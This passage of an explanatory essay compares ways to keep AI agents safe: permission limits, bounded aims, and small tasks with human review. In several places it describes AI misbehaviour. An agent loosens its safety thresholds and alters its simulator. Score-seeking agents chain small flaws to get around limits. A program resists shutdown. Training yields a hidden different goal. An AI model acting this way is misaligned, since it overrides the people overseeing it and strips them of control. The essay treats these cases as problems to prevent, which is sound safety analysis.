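People who accept these difficulties still disagree about what to do. Some would rely on limits outside the agent, others would change its aims, and others would avoid giving it open-ended tasks.

#### Limits outside the agent

If an agent's account doesn't have permission to delete a database, the agent can't delete it. Engineers can set such a limit without working out the agent's goal, and can test it before they use it. The limit protects equally against a maximiser, a confused model and an attacker who has taken control of either.

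Even the grid example partly supports this view. The agent loosened the safety thresholds and altered the simulator because it had permission to change both. The European rule that machines may not alter their own safety limits would have prevented it from loosening the thresholds, and the same principle would cover the simulator.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and describes how to limit them. For each level of autonomy, the operator specifies the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must provide, the checks it can't bypass, a budget and a way to undo changes. For example, an agent may be allowed to draft a change but not apply it. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change a network's settings themselves,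 where limits matter most.

The main weakness of outside limits is that they cover only the routes to harm someone has considered. Soares compares the problem to computer security, where an attacker may combine a dozen small flaws that are each harmless alone. An agent that searches for ways to raise its score could find such combinations without hostile intent. Current agents probably search less thoroughly than the argument assumes, but more capable ones may not.

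#### Bounded aims

If an agent is looking for a way around its limits, the people who set them have to be right every time. An agent that never looks for a way around them would be safer. Soares argues that developers shouldn't run a program that would try to resist being shut down, even if they are convinced the attempt would fail.

Bounded aims would also help where permissions are too crude. No access rule can let an agent write persuasive product descriptions while blocking every misleading one. An agent that aimed only for a reasonable increase in sales would have less reason to mislead customers.

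Each known remedy has a serious gap, and developers may not be able to give a system the aim they choose. *Take Goodhart Seriously* suggests that training for one goal can produce a model with another. If so, training for a bounded goal could fail in the same way. A developer can test a permission by trying the forbidden action, but no equally simple test shows that an aim has stayed bounded. Bounded aims are therefore worth researching, but they are a poor substitute for a permission that a company could set today.

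#### Smaller tasks with a human check between them

An owner can also replace "improve the website" with a series of tasks that do have an end:

| Task | What counts as done | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| List the broken links | The agent has tested every link | None, because the agent only reads |
| Make product pages load within two seconds | Measured load times on a copy of the site | Before the new pages go live |
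| Rewrite the delivery page | No mechanical test | A person reads it before publication |
| Decide what to improve next | No mechanical test | The owner decides |

The first two tasks are like filling a tank, so the ordinary methods work again. The open-ended part remains, but the owner now handles it and can change direction when they learn something new. For example, if faster pages don't increase sales, they can try clearer prices.

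Marklund and colleagues offer some theoretical support, with a result that applies to a score the designer fixes before the agent starts. Feedback during the work would reduce what the designer has to specify in advance, because a person can object to what they see and the agent can ask when it is unsure. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such feedback prevents catastrophe to future research.

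Reviewing forty tasks for 15 minutes each takes ten hours of people's time, which may be more than the work is worth, and reviewers may start to approve changes out of habit.

Reviewing each change separately can also miss their combined effect. Suppose an agent gives a sensible reason for adding one question to the order form, and the owner agrees. If this happens ten times, customers face ten more questions and many give up, although no single change looked harmful. Boeing's MCAS had the same flaw because it limited each command but not the total. The owner should therefore occasionally compare the whole site with the original, not only with last week's version.
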